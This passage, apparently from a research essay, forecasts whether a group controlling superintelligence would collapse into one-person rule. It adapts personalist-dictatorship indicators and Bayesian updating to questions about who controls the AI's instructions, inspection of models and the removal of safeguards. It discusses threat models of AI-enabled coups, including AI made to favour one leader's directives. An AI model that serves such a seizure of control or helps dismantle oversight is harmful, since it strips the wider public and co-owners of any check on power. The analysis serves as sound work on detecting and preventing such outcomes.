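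If widening became impossible and the chance of narrowing never fell to zero, every group would eventually end up under one ruler. With a 1 percent chance each year, about 39 percent of groups would get there within fifty years and 99 percent within five hundred. This is the best argument for taking even a low three-year forecast seriously. But an agreement that nobody could break would reduce the chance of narrowing to zero.

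The model also leaves out the overthrow of the whole group, which has ended many regimes before their coalitions could narrow much further. Rose Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that Nazi Germany fell to rival powers and that the Soviet Union lost a visible competition with them. A group that controlled the entire world would have no such rivals, so its members would have longer to turn on one another.

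### What the rate can't predict

A group's chance of coming under sole rule doesn't show which member would become the ruler. If five evenly matched people had a 50 percent chance of coming under sole rule, each would have a 10 percent chance of being the ruler. Members of real groups are rarely so evenly matched. The first ruler has an advantage, but in Egypt Naguib lost the top post to Nasser. In a group that controls superintelligence, the strongest contender may be a technical chief with no public title.

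The rate also can't be converted into a pace for an AI-run conflict, because AI would speed up only some parts of politics. If everything went ten times as fast, three years would shrink to under four months. But while AI could draft a plan to remove a colleague in minutes, building robots, moving loyal people into posts and persuading a frightened ally might take about as long as before. Forecasters should therefore avoid precise dates, and could instead predict what will happen before the group's first change of ruler or its first serious dispute over the AI.

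The dictatorship scores don't measure a ruler's values either, so two rulers with the same score may want very different things. We also shouldn't treat the winner as a random member of the group, because people who win such struggles may be unusually ambitious, willing to betray friends, or frightened. We can't tell which from the rate, and what the winner is like matters more to everyone outside the group than whether there is one ruler or five.

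Whether a group shares power is also a separate question from whether it shares wealth. A sole ruler with enormous resources could give everyone a comfortable life while giving up very little of his wealth, and a ruling council could keep everything for itself. People could also grow richer while losing political power. In a scenario that Hadshar described to Qureshi, elections continue and voters choose whoever promises the best handouts, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

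Past dictators all aged and needed other people, so the rate at which they came to rule alone can't show that sole rule would be permanent with superintelligence. That depends on what the technology can do, and the forecaster has to argue for permanence separately.

### Signs that should move the forecast

Once a group exists, evidence about its behavior should soon outweigh the starting rate. The eight indicators behind the personalism index translate fairly naturally into questions about AI.

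| Sign in past dictatorships | Question about a group with superintelligence |
|---|---|
| High office depends on loyalty to the ruler | Who appoints the staff who train, test and run the AI? |
| He creates a new support party | Has the leader moved control of the AI into a new organization that he founded? |
| He controls appointments to the party's executive committee | Who chooses the people who have to approve major orders? |
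| That committee is absent or merely approves his decisions | When did it last refuse him something, and did the refusal hold? |
| He personally controls the security apparatus | Who can change the AI's instructions, and whose orders does it follow when members disagree? |
| He promotes loyal officers or retires others | Is he replacing security engineers and commanders with friends, or with AI that answers to him? |
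| He creates a paramilitary force or guard | Does he have chips, models or robots that the other members can't inspect? |
| He jails or kills officers without a fair trial | Has anyone lost access to the AI, or been arrested, without the procedure the group agreed on? |

These signs shouldn't all count equally. How far one should move the forecast depends on how much more often it appears in groups that are heading for sole rule than in groups that aren't:

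new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if heading for sole rule / chance if not)

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that 90 percent of leaders heading for sole rule fill posts with loyal friends, but so do 75 percent of other leaders. Seeing a leader do this raises a 10 percent forecast of sole rule only to 12 percent. Suppose also that within the first year, 60 percent of those heading for sole rule gain the ability to change the AI's instructions without anyone else's consent, compared with 10 percent of the others. Seeing a leader gain this ability raises the forecast from 10 to 40 percent. If the leader hasn't gained it by the end of the year, the forecast falls to about 5 percent.

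In the historical data, too, loyal appointments are weak evidence on their own. According to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, rulers whose first military move was limited to such appointments had an average personalism score of 0.14 over their first three years, while those who took control of the security services at the same time averaged 0.35. Part of that gap is automatic, because control of the security services is one of the score's eight indicators. The gap still supports paying more attention to who holds command than to who is appointed.

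A sign can also be so close to the outcome that it gives no warning. By the time one person can retrain the AI alone, the forecast may already have come true. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) handles a similar problem with elected leaders partly by recording facts from before the leader took office, which his later conduct could not have influenced. One of the most informative was whether he had created the party that backed him. The nearest equivalent here would be whether one member founded the company that built the AI and chose its board, which people could check years before any seizure of power. This is only an analogy, because the paper's index covers democracies.

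Some of the best evidence concerns safeguards, especially who removes them. Forethought recommends several independent suppliers of military AI, a ban on any one person directing enough of it to stage a coup, and security rules strong enough to bind a company's senior executives. If a leader asks for an exemption from the security rules, or cancels the second supplier's contract to save time, forecasters should raise their estimate of the chance that he will end up ruling alone, even if his reasons sound sensible. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials resign in protest when a president deploys AI that puts his directives first. Resignations like these, and mass layoffs in security posts, are among the few signs that outsiders could see.

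A failed attempt to remove the leader is another reason to raise the probability of one-person rule. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* shows that past rulers tended to gain power after surviving a coup. After such an attempt in a group with superintelligence, the forecaster should watch for the leader asking for temporary sole command of the AI. If the others agree, the forecaster should find out who can end that command.
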